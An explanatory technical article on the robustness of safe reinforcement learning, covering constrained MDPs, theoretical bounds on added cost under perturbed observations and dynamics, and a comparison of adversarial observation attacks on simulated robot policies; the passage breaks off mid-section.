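# Robustness of safe reinforcement learning to adversarial perturbations of observations and dynamics

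## Safe reinforcement learning and the ways an adversary can disturb it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more numerical reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost under a limit. Much of the training takes place in simulators, where sensor readings are accurate and the physics never changes. The agent's behaviour is robust if the cost still stays under the limit when a sensor reading is slightly wrong or a road is more slippery than it was in training, even if an adversary has chosen the error that does the most damage.

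The example throughout is a car that drives fast between two boundaries. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran experiments on a simulated version, which they call Car-Run, in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*.

### The constrained problem

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in some state s, for the car its position and velocity. The agent takes an action a, such as a turn of the wheel. The environment then draws the next state s′ from the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the rule by which the agent acts: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Each step yields a reward r and a cost c, and two sums describe how a policy fares on average:

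V_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

V_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The first is the reward return and the second is the cost return. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a collision 200 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as one now. In Car-Run, the reward is the progress towards a distant target. Each step outside the boundaries adds 1 to the cost, and so does each step above the speed limit. A run lasts 200 steps and the cost limit is 5.

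In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises the reward return V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ, where V_c(π) is the cost return and κ is the cost threshold. Liu and colleagues object to the alternative of maximising the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, because it sets by hand a weight that the constraint would otherwise determine, and because the resulting score is hard to interpret.

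Lagrangian methods find the weight during training. They replace the constrained problem with

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ),

in which the multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost. PPO-Lagrangian, the method that Liu and colleagues attacked most, is an example. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps and *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) classes as "safety-agnostic". In each round the program runs the current policy, estimates both returns, and takes a PPO step towards a higher V_r − λV_c. Then it raises λ if the measured cost exceeded κ, and lowers it, though never below zero, if there was room to spare. As long as the car crosses the boundaries too often, crossing grows more expensive, until it no longer pays. Simple updates of λ tend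 to overshoot and oscillate, so Liu and colleagues used a variant in which a feedback controller sets it. Even then the method promises little about the road to the solution. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that safety holds only once training has converged, and that finding and adjusting λ is the main difficulty.

### A limit on the total and a limit at every step

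The constraint V_c ≤ κ limits a cost that is summed over the steps of a run and averaged over runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still cross the boundary. With the limit of 5 and no discounting, a policy that spends four steps beyond the boundary in every run is allowed, because its expected cost is 4. A policy that drives perfectly in nine runs out of ten and spends 40 steps beyond the boundary in the tenth has the same expected cost. This may be acceptable if the boundary is a painted line, but if it is a wall, neither policy is safe in any ordinary sense.

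A stricter constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the total to stay under the threshold with probability 1, which rules out the second policy but not the first. A limit that must hold at every step rules out both. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limiting the total for things like energy consumption and calls the stepwise limit indispensable for avoiding accidents, although its own stepwise formula still averages over the actions the policy might take in the current state. Maintaining a stepwise limit despite a disturbance requires other tools, chiefly the robust invariant sets of control theory, which are sets of states from which the car can stay safe forever.

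A tight enough limit on the expected total cost can replace a limit on the probability of an accident. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers runs of T+1 steps and assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to an unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to a safe one. Without discounting, an expected total of at most zero then means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. For δ = 0.01, this allows an average of one unsafe step per hundred runs, whereas Car-Run allows five per run. The converse doesn't hold, since a car that leaves the road in one run out of a hundred but stays off it for 40 steps meets the limit on probability and breaks the limit on the total. The two limits are equivalent at κ = 0 when costs can't be negative, because an average of zero then rules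 out any run with a positive cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) accordingly set the threshold of all ten of its baseline algorithms to 0.

Most CMDP methods nevertheless use cumulative cost, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and so do Liu and colleagues. They call a policy safe if its total cost per episode, averaged over episodes, stays within a set limit.

### Three ways to disturb the car

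Suppose first that the adversary falsifies the car's sensed position, replacing the true state s with a false one, ν(s). The policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the car moves from where it really is, so the next state comes from p(·|s,a). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. They confine ν(s) to a set of states near s, because the problem would be trivial if the adversary could report any state. This set is usually a norm ball, ‖ν(s) − s‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. For Car-Run, Liu and colleagues used the maximum norm and ε = 0.05, so each number in the observation may be off by up to 0.05, and all may be off at once. They halved the budget for simulated drones and four-legged robots,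 which are harder to train.

Papers differ in what they assume this adversary knows. In the basic theory, it knows the true state and bases its false reading on that state alone, so the same state always produces the same false reading. The attacks of Liu and colleagues also use the policy's network and learned estimates of future reward and cost. Other attacks need less information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an adversary that only needs to run the agent and watch what happens, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) attacks safe controllers whose internals are inaccessible. *TCRL* (2026) studies perturbations that are linked from one step to the next.

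Now suppose the readings are accurate but the road is icy. The same turn of the wheel produces a different motion, so the transition probabilities have changed. The designer doesn't know the new probabilities exactly but can specify an uncertainty set of candidates, such as all the transition models that result from friction within some range. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the resulting problem as a maximum over policies of a minimum over models. The policy is chosen first and the adversary responds with the worst model for it, so the adversary in effect knows the policy in advance.

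The adversary may also push the car. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second agent to apply forces to simulated robots, such as a force on the foot of a one-legged hopper. Both agents observe the true state and act at the same step, and the next state depends on both actions. The adversary's budget is the maximum size of the force. If it is zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is unreasonably large, the adversary can always prevent the robot from completing its task. Pinto and colleagues meant the forces to substitute for errors in the model. For example, higher friction amounts to an extra force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. A push and a change in friction are therefore both dynamics perturbations, and the choice between the two descriptions depends mostly on which one the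 designer can bound more easily.

Their adversary aimed only to lower the reward. When there is a constraint, an adversary can also try to make the agent violate it. A push from the front slows the car and lowers its reward, while a push from the side may send it over the boundary and raise its cost. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) notes more generally that the worst action against the reward may differ from the worst action against the constraint, so a method that trains against a single adversary working on a weighted sum of the two may fail.

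### Worst cases, noise and corrupted training

A policy that copes with ordinary sensor noise usually doesn't cope with an adversary. Independent random errors point in different directions and partly cancel over a run. An adversary can make every error point towards the wall, or save the largest error for when the car is next to it. Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the difference on four simulated robots trained with PPO, adding either uniform random noise or perturbations from their learned adversary, with the same budget for both. The figures are average rewards over 50 episodes.

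| Robot | Budget ε | No perturbation | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | −660 |

The Ant lost less than a tenth of its reward to random noise, but the adversary made it walk in the wrong direction. These agents had no safety constraint, so the table is evidence only about reward. A learned adversary also only approximates the worst case, so the true worst case may be worse. The same reasoning still applies to costs. A policy that keeps its cost return under the threshold for every perturbation in the ball also does so for random noise that stays in the ball, but a test with random noise can't show that the policy stays under the threshold for every perturbation.

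All these disturbances act on a policy after training. Corruption of the training data, called poisoning, is a separate problem and is not covered here. For example, someone who alters the recorded costs so that crossing the boundary appears to have zero cost produces a policy that is unsafe even when every later reading is accurate. Adversarial training also perturbs the agent while it learns, but the designer adds those perturbations to prepare the policy for later attacks.

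### When a false reading amounts to a change in the dynamics

Observation and dynamics perturbations look like different problems, and for a policy that no longer changes they are closer than they seem. A false reading touches nothing in the world directly. Its only effect is on the action, and the action's only effect is on the next state and on the reward and cost of the step. Averaging over actions gives the probability that the car moves from s to s′ under the adversary ν:

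P_ν(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) p(s′|s,a)

Suppose the car is close to the right-hand boundary. Given its true position, the policy steers left with probability 0.9 and drives straight with probability 0.1. Steering left is always safe, and driving straight crosses the boundary half the time, so the chance of crossing is 0.05. If the adversary reports a position nearer the middle of the road, where the policy drives straight with probability 0.9, the chance of crossing rises to 0.45. An observer who saw only the car's true positions couldn't tell whether its readings had been false or its tyres had lost grip.

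The same rewriting helps the attacker. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that, against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is the false state it reports and the transitions follow the formula above. An optimal deterministic adversary therefore exists, and standard reinforcement learning can search for it. Liu and colleagues extended the result to adversaries that maximise cost.

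However, a false reading can only make the policy respond as it would in some nearby state. A policy that steers identically in all those states is therefore immune to false readings, even if it drives poorly. Ice can make the car move in ways that no steering command would on a dry road, and the uncertainty set for the dynamics is the same for every policy.

The two kinds of disturbance differ more when the policy can still be chosen. With a fixed change in friction, the agent still faces an MDP, because it receives the true state and can learn the right response to each one. False readings hide the true state. With ε = 0.05, two positions up to 0.1 apart can yield the same reading, and a policy that uses only the current reading must respond identically to both, even if the car should steer left in one and drive straight in the other. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that,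 for a fixed adversary, the agent's problem is a partially observable MDP, the standard model for acting on incomplete information. Past observations help in this setting because they narrow down where the car can be.

They demonstrated this on a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary could shift the reported cell by one. The agent's policy was optimal for the undisturbed grid and used no neural network, so approximation errors did not affect the result. The adversary still led it into a trap repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states nearly removed the adversary's effect. On the larger simulated robots, memory alone was not enough. The reward of an Ant trained with a memory network but without an adversary still fell from 5696 to −513.

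When an adversary falsifies an agent's observations, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other in all states. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward under false observations, while one that acts at random does better. No memoryless policy is best in every state of this example, because protecting the value of one state means giving up some of the value of another.

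## Why the best safe policy lies close to violating its constraint

Suppose the car has learned the best driving policy that its constraint allows. Liu and colleagues argue that the constrained problem itself makes this policy fragile. Exceeding the cost limit usually earns more reward, so the best safe policy uses its whole cost allowance, and any disturbance that then raises its cost breaks the constraint. Their proof covers optimal policies and explains only part of what happens to trained ones.

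### Tempting policies

A policy is feasible if its cost return stays within the threshold, V_c(π) ≤ κ. An optimal policy, π*, is a feasible policy with the highest reward return. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the optimal one, V_r(π) > V_r(π*). In Car-Run, a car that ignores the speed limit travels farther in its 200 steps, so a policy of always speeding is tempting.

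Every tempting policy, meaning one that earns more reward than the optimal safe policy π*, violates the constraint. If it satisfied the constraint, π* would not be optimal.

Whether tempting policies exist depends on the threshold κ. If κ is loose enough, every policy is feasible and ordinary reinforcement learning solves the problem, which is why Liu and colleagues leave such cases aside. Because the cost return adds up costs over many steps, only a threshold of C_m/(1−γ) or more guarantees this, where C_m is the largest cost of a single step. Liu and colleagues suggest that any threshold above C_m is loose enough, but Car-Run is a counterexample. C_m is 2 there, since a car can be out of bounds and speeding at once, yet speeding remains tempting with a limit of 5.

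An adversary that falsifies the readings of an optimal policy can break the constraint just by raising the reward the policy earns. The behaviour of a policy π under such an adversary ν, written π∘ν, is itself a policy for the original problem, because the environment hasn't changed. If π is optimal and π∘ν earns more reward, then π∘ν is by definition a tempting policy, and its cost is over the limit. This reasoning fails for changed dynamics, since a car with better tyres may earn more reward without crossing any boundary. It also fails if π is not optimal, because the adversary may raise its reward without taking it past that of π*.

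### The optimal policy spends its whole allowance

Now take a problem with a tempting policy π′, and suppose that the optimal policy left some of its allowance unused, so that V_c(π*) < κ. Before each run, the agent could toss a biased coin, follow π′ for the whole run with probability α, and follow π* otherwise. Both returns of this mixture are weighted averages of the returns of the two policies. Choosing

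α = (κ − V_c(π*)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π*))

brings the cost return to exactly κ, so the mixture is feasible. It also earns more than π*, because π′ earns more and α is above zero. That contradicts the optimality of π*, so V_c(π*) must equal κ.

For example, suppose κ is 5, a safe policy has a cost of 2 and a reward of 500, and a tempting policy has a cost of 14 and a reward of 620. Then α is 3/12, or 0.25, and the mixture has a cost of 5 and a reward of 530, so the safe policy is not optimal.

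Liu and colleagues point out that the equality holds only on average over runs. In the example, three quarters of the runs have an average cost of 2 and the rest average 14, so the overall average is 5, though there may be no single run with that cost.

The proof also needs an agent that remembers the coin toss, whereas an ordinary policy π(a|s) depends only on the current state. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the result for a larger class of policies, which can also use a bit that the agent draws at the start of the run and keeps. They write that this enlargement isn't always necessary, because in most environments the pairs of reward and cost returns that ordinary policies can reach form a connected set, so some ordinary policy lies exactly on the threshold. That is not quite enough to prove the result for ordinary policies, since the policy on the threshold might earn less reward than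 another with a cost of 2.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equality without the stored bit for problems with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure,

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Both returns are linear in ρ. The occupancy measures of memoryless policies form a convex set, so a weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some third memoryless policy. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives that policy's action probabilities. The third policy randomises at every step, in the proportions in which the coin-tossing agent would have acted in that state, and collects the same two returns. Continuous state spaces have a similar property: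 according to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), every policy, with or without memory, has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless randomised one.

The agent needs the randomness. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes that the optimal policy of a CMDP, unlike that of an ordinary MDP, may have to be stochastic. If the car in the example couldn't mix its two policies, it would have to take the one with a cost of 2 and leave 3 of the allowed cost unused. A neural network that can't represent the mixture can fall short in a similar way. Fan and colleagues extend their theorem to networks only where the network can reach the true constrained optimum.

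### Trained policies often stay well inside the limit

The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with PPO-Lagrangian give a first test of the theory. Besides the Run task, they used a Circle task, which rewards a robot for moving around a circle but confines it to a region narrower than the circle. The cost limit was 5 in every task. The figures are averages over 50 episodes and five training seeds, measured without an adversary.

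| Task | Average cost per run | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 3% |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 0% |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 26% |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 26% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 91% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 89% |

Only the last two policies are near the threshold. Fan and colleagues observe more generally that standard gradient methods often settle inside the feasible region. One reason they give is that many methods check only whether the cost is under the limit, so a policy with a large reserve passes as easily as one with none.

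In Car-Run, using the rest of the allowance would also have added very little reward. One of the attacks in the next section raised the car's cost to about 184 and its reward from 561 to 625. If that behaviour is the tempting policy π′ in the mixing argument, choosing it with probability α = 0.026 would use up the remaining 4.84 of the allowance and add 1.7 to the reward, or 0.3%. So the trained policy isn't exactly optimal, but its reward had a standard deviation of 1.1, and a training algorithm that works from noisy estimates could easily miss an improvement of this size.

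The saturated constraint therefore can't fully explain why trained policies are fragile. The Car-Run policy used only 3% of its allowed cost, yet small false readings raised its cost by 38 times the unused portion. Being close to the threshold would explain only a slight violation. Explaining such a large increase requires looking at how strongly the policy reacts to its readings and how close it drives to danger.

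### Sensitive policies and nearby boundaries

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) states that small changes to the input can mislead ordinary neural networks, especially when the input is high-dimensional, such as an image. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) notes that neural policies have sensitivity problems similar to those of image classifiers.

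A Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. Liu and colleagues define it as a number L such that, for nearby states s and s′,

D_TV[π(·|s′), π(·|s)] ≤ L‖s′ − s‖.

D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum over all actions of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the earlier steering example, the policy turned left with probability 0.9 given its true position and 0.1 given a false one, so the distance is 0.8. If the false position is within 0.05 of the true one, L is at least 16.

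For the kind of policy that Liu and colleagues trained, L also depends on how random the actions are. The network outputs a mean, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around it. If the action is one-dimensional with standard deviation σ, and its mean moves by at most K per unit of change in the observation, then L is about 0.4K/σ. With K = 2, L is 8 for σ = 0.1 and 80 for σ = 0.01. A deterministic policy that changes its steering smoothly with position has no finite L, because even a tiny change in the action produces two distributions that don't overlap. For such policies, one can instead limit how much the action changes per unit of change in the observation, as *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) does for humanoid robots.

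Physical closeness to danger is different from closeness to the cost threshold. A car can spend the whole run a centimetre from the wall and still have a cost return of zero. The rewards in these tasks encourage such driving. In the Circle task, the reward formula divides the robot's progress by one plus its distance from the circle. Part of the circle lies outside the safe region, so where the robot can't follow the circle safely, it earns more reward by running along the region's edge. In the Run task, a car just below the speed limit incurs no cost, but one burst of acceleration is enough to put it over.

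Liu and colleagues measure this closeness by p_s, the highest probability that any action leads to an unsafe state at the next step. It is 0 for a slow car in the middle of the road and may be 1 for a fast car beside the boundary.

### Bounds on the added cost

Suppose the adversary falsifies a single reading, in state s, and leaves the rest of the run alone. If the reading is off by at most ε, the action probabilities shift by at most Lε in total variation. Whatever action the car then takes, the expected cost of the current step is at most p_s C_m, and all later steps together cost at most γC_m/(1−γ). From this, Liu and colleagues derive

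added cost ≤ 2Lε (p_s C_m + γC_m/(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.99, L = 1, ε = 0.05 and C_m = 1, the bound is 0.1 × (p_s + 99), or about 10. Lowering p_s from 1 to 0 reduces it by only 1%, so the formula gives little support to the sensible advice that Liu and colleagues draw from the p_s term, which is that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. Distance matters mostly through the cost of later steps, and the bound assumes the maximum cost at every one of those steps, forever.

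If the adversary may falsify every reading, and the Lipschitz condition holds in every state, a feasible policy satisfies

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) (max_s p_s + γ/(1−γ)).

The term 1/(1−γ) adds up the one-step damage over the run. The term after it accounts for states the car visits only because of false readings. If L or ε is zero, the right-hand side equals κ.

With the same numbers as before and max_s p_s = 1, the bound on the added cost is 0.1 × 2080 × 100 = 20,800. This bound is useless because the discounted cost return can't exceed 100. The bound is also useless for Car-Run itself, where γ is 0.995 and C_m is 2. Even for a policy as smooth as L = 1, the formula gives about 326,000, while the highest possible cost return is 400.

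With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, however, the added cost is at most 0.002 × 10.36 × 10, or about 0.2 out of a possible 10. This guarantee is useful only for short-horizon problems, because at γ = 0.9 a collision 50 steps ahead counts about 0.5% as much as one now.

Part of the excess comes from the proof, and a different argument avoids it. Suppose the adversary falsifies only the first reading, then the first two, and so on. Each extra false reading adds at most the one-step bound, discounted to the step at which it occurs, so the total is at most the one-step bound divided by 1−γ. This argument doesn't need the correction for newly visited states, because the one-step bound already holds in every state. In the example where the bound was useless, the new bound is 1,000, which is still ten times the highest possible cost.

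### The same argument for changed dynamics

The corresponding result for dynamics is the simulation lemma, a standard result that bounds how much a fixed policy's return can change between two models of the environment. It is usually stated for reward, but the same proof applies to cost, which is also a discounted sum. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) proves a version for constrained problems that covers both reward and cost.

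Suppose that, in every state and for every action, the new transition probabilities differ from the nominal ones by at most β in total variation, and that the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action. Let Δ be the largest change in the cost return over all starting states. At the first step, the new dynamics send at most a fraction β of the probability to different states, and a different state can be worse by at most C_m/(1−γ). From the next state onwards the two cost returns differ by at most Δ again. Discounting both parts by γ gives

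Δ ≤ γβC_m/(1−γ) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γβC_m/(1−γ)².

The policy's Lipschitz constant doesn't appear in this bound, so making the policy smoother doesn't improve the guarantee on ice. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version whose constant factor is twice as large, but which averages the shift over the states and actions that the policy visits in one of the two models. A policy that avoids the ice fares better under this version, because a slippery patch where the car never drives adds nothing to the bound.

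The standard bound also exceeds the highest possible cost when γ is close to 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the recursion, which moves another β of the probability to worse states at every step until it has moved more than there is. They track the overlap between the two models' state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1−β of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1−β)ᵗ. This gives

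Δ ≤ C_m [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−β))],

and a pair of two-state problems attains it exactly, so no better bound in terms of β and γ alone exists.

As the previous section showed, a false reading also changes the transition probabilities between the car's true states, so the overlap argument applies to observation perturbations too. Both the transition probabilities and the expected cost of each step shift by at most a fraction Lε of their maximum. The table compares all these bounds for C_m = 1, L = 1 and max_s p_s = 1, with equal shifts for dynamics (β) and observations (Lε).

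| | γ = 0.99, shift 0.05 | γ = 0.9, shift 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible cost return | 100 | 10 |
| Observations: bound of Liu and colleagues | 20,800 | 0.21 |
| Observations: overlap argument | 84 | 0.10 |
| Dynamics: standard simulation lemma | 495 | 0.09 |
| Dynamics: bound of Lobel and Parr | 83 | 0.09 |

A better proof thus lowers the bound from 20,800 to 84, but an increase of 84 can actually occur. Suppose a car never leaves the road when its readings are accurate, but false readings give it a 5% chance at each step of leaving the road for good, with a cost of 1 per step from then on. Its cost return rises from 0 to 84. The policy was smooth and had used none of its allowance, yet it fails because small errors repeat over a long horizon and the damage is permanent.

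Even a policy with a cost return far below its threshold is guaranteed to stay feasible only under very small changes in the dynamics. For a policy with a discounted cost return of 0.16, a threshold of 5, γ = 0.99 and C_m = 1, the bound of Lobel and Parr guarantees feasibility only if the dynamics shift by no more than about 0.0005. A policy exactly on its threshold has no such guarantee for any shift above zero.

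Total variation is a crude measure for robots, however. If the simulated car stops at exactly 1.00 metres and the real one at exactly 1.01 metres, the two outcomes don't overlap and the distance is 1, the largest possible. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability has to move, is only 0.01. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use it to bound the real cost return by the average cost return over a set of simulators plus

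γL_C/(1−γ) × the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real transitions,

where L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the real cost return as a function of the starting state. The mismatch term means that a policy can meet its constraint in simulation and break it on the real robot. L_C is large if a small change in position decides between a clean run and a crash, so for a car that drives beside a wall even an error of one centimetre can make the bound large. The designer also can't compute the bound in advance, because both L_C and the distance depend on the real system.

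## Attacks on what the policy observes

The bounds in the previous section are upper limits on the cost that false readings can add. Attacks provide lower limits, since the worst case is at least as bad as the result of any attack. Liu and colleagues compared five attacks on policies trained without an adversary. Researchers later studied how much an attacker has to know about the policy.

### Effectiveness and stealth

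Liu and colleagues judge an attack ν on a policy π by two differences:

effectiveness = V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π)

stealth = V_r(π∘ν) − V_r(π)

An attack is effective if it adds any cost, and stealthy if it doesn't reduce the reward return. An effective attack need not violate the constraint. If it raises the cost from 0.16 to 3.7 and the limit is 5, the policy is still feasible. An effective attack is certain to violate the constraint only when the policy's cost was already exactly at the limit.

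The case for measuring stealth is that operators can usually monitor speed and progress, whereas a collision gives no warning. A car that suddenly makes poor progress may alert its operator in time. Liu and colleagues count only losses of reward against an attack's stealth, because a car that arrives late looks faulty and one that arrives early may not. The assumption that early arrival may go unnoticed is doubtful where normal performance varies little. In Car-Run, the strongest attacks raised the reward by more than 50 times its usual standard deviation. An alarm for unusually high reward would have detected them if the operator had measured the car's progress with a sensor that the adversary hadn't falsified.

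### Why lowering the reward is a poor test

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning mostly aimed to reduce the reward. In a driving task, the easiest way to do that may be to slow the car down, and a slow car rarely leaves the road. Liu and colleagues tested a reward-minimising attack on four of their tasks. It cut the reward by 12% in Car-Run and by 57% in Ant-Circle, but the average cost stayed between 0 and 1.17, well under the limit of 5. A policy can therefore stay safe under this kind of attack and still be unsafe against an adversary with a different aim.

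Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a more formal version of the argument. They write the task in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" and "always keep a metre from the wall". Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive if the agent meets the requirement by some margin and negative if it fails. The task's value is the smaller of the goal and safety values. While a safe agent is still on its way, the goal value is negative and the safety value is positive, so the task's value equals the goal value. An attacker who lowers the task's value therefore drives the agent away from the goal, but not necessarily closer to a wall.

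The argument is weaker for policies trained with a Lagrangian method, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker trying to lower the penalised reward r − λc can do so by raising the cost c as well as by lowering the reward r.

### Five attacks

All five attacks replace the true state s with a false reading s̃ inside the ball of radius ε around s, and they differ in how they choose s̃.

The random attack draws s̃ uniformly from the ball. It needs no knowledge of the policy.

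The Maximum Action Difference attack (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 for ordinary reinforcement learning, chooses the s̃ that maximises

D_KL[π(·|s̃) ‖ π(·|s)].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Liu and colleagues' policies draw actions from a normal distribution whose spread doesn't depend on the state, so the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the mean action, each divided by the variance. The attack therefore searches for the reading that changes the steering most, regardless of whether the car then turns towards the wall or away from it.

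Adaptive MAD applies the same perturbation, but only in states where the estimated future cost is high. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack applies in the riskiest tenth of states. They reasoned that changing the car's action in the middle of the road does little harm.

The Maximum Cost attack chooses the s̃ that maximises

E[Q_c(s,a)], with a drawn from π(·|s̃).

Q_c(s,a) is the expected cost return if the car takes action a in its true state s and follows π from then on. The policy chooses the action based on the false reading, but the action's outcome depends on the true state. The Maximum Reward attack is the same but uses Q_r, the corresponding expected reward return, instead of Q_c.

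In practice, the attacker estimates Q_c and Q_r with neural networks called critics and follows their gradients to a harmful reading, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per step. These critics describe a policy that sees accurate readings from the next step onwards. In both attacks, the attacker therefore chooses each false reading greedily, as if it were the last, even though another follows at every step. An optimal attack would account for the later false readings and could be worse for the car.

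### Why raising the reward also raises the cost

The Maximum Reward attack has the same aim as ordinary training, which is to increase reward. It is dangerous because the constraint limits how much reward a safe policy can earn. Any behaviour that earns more than the optimal safe policy π*, called "tempting" behaviour, therefore breaks the constraint.

The Lagrangian shows how much cost must come with the extra reward. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, where some policy stays strictly under the limit, there is a multiplier λ for which π* also maximises V_r − λV_c over all policies. The attacked behaviour π*∘ν is one of those policies, so

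V_r(π*∘ν) − λV_c(π*∘ν) ≤ V_r(π*) − λV_c(π*).

If tempting policies exist, λ is positive, and rearranging gives

added cost ≥ added reward / λ.

For example, if λ is 0.5, an attack that raises the reward return by 10 must raise the cost return by at least 20. When λ is small, the constraint reduces the agent's reward only a little, and even a slight gain in reward implies a large added cost.

Liu and colleagues prove that the Maximum Reward attack on an optimal policy is effective and stealthy, but only if the budget is large enough for the attack to raise the reward. The theorem doesn't specify how large that is. If the policy responds almost identically to every reading in the ball, there may be no false reading that raises the reward, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. It also doesn't cover suboptimal trained policies, such as the one for Car-Run.

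### Results on undefended policies

Liu and colleagues ran the attacks on the PPO-Lagrangian policies from the previous section. The Run and Circle tasks come from the simulated benchmark Bullet-Safety-Gym. The table gives the average cost per episode, again over five training seeds with 50 episodes each. The cost limit is 5, and ε is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Maximum Cost | Maximum Reward |
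|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.66 | 0.04 | 3.70 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 20.53 | 48.30 | 1.76 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 2.24 | 7.13 | 2.53 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 29.56 | 4.91 | 21.85 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 14.26 | 42.04 | 29.04 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 4.86 | 4.90 | 5.26 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

The two critic-based attacks pushed the policy over the cost limit in all six tasks. A run of Car-Run lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 with a standard deviation below 1 probably means that the car was speeding for the rest of the run once it had accelerated. The pattern is the same in Drone-Run, with a cost of 79 in 100 steps. Both attacks reached this ceiling, so we can't tell from these two tasks which attack is stronger.

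Random noise alone pushed the cost over the limit in four of the six tasks. The average cost in Car-Circle under random noise was 29.56, so the animations Liu and colleagues published of the car coping with this noise do not show typical runs.

MAD is an unreliable test of safety. In Car-Circle it cut the reward from 447 to 181 and left the average cost just inside the limit, because the car performed badly but mostly stayed in the safe region. But in Drone-Circle it did more damage than any other attack. Liu and colleagues describe the adaptive version of MAD as stronger than the original, but it produced the higher cost in only three of the six tasks, perhaps partly because it perturbs far fewer readings than the other attacks.

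### When Maximum Reward beats Maximum Cost

If both critic-based attacks solved their problems exactly, Maximum Cost would reach the highest cost the budget allows, and Maximum Reward could not exceed it. Yet Maximum Reward produced a much higher cost than Maximum Cost in Ant-Run and Car-Circle. It also produced a higher cost in Ant-Circle, though by less than one standard deviation.

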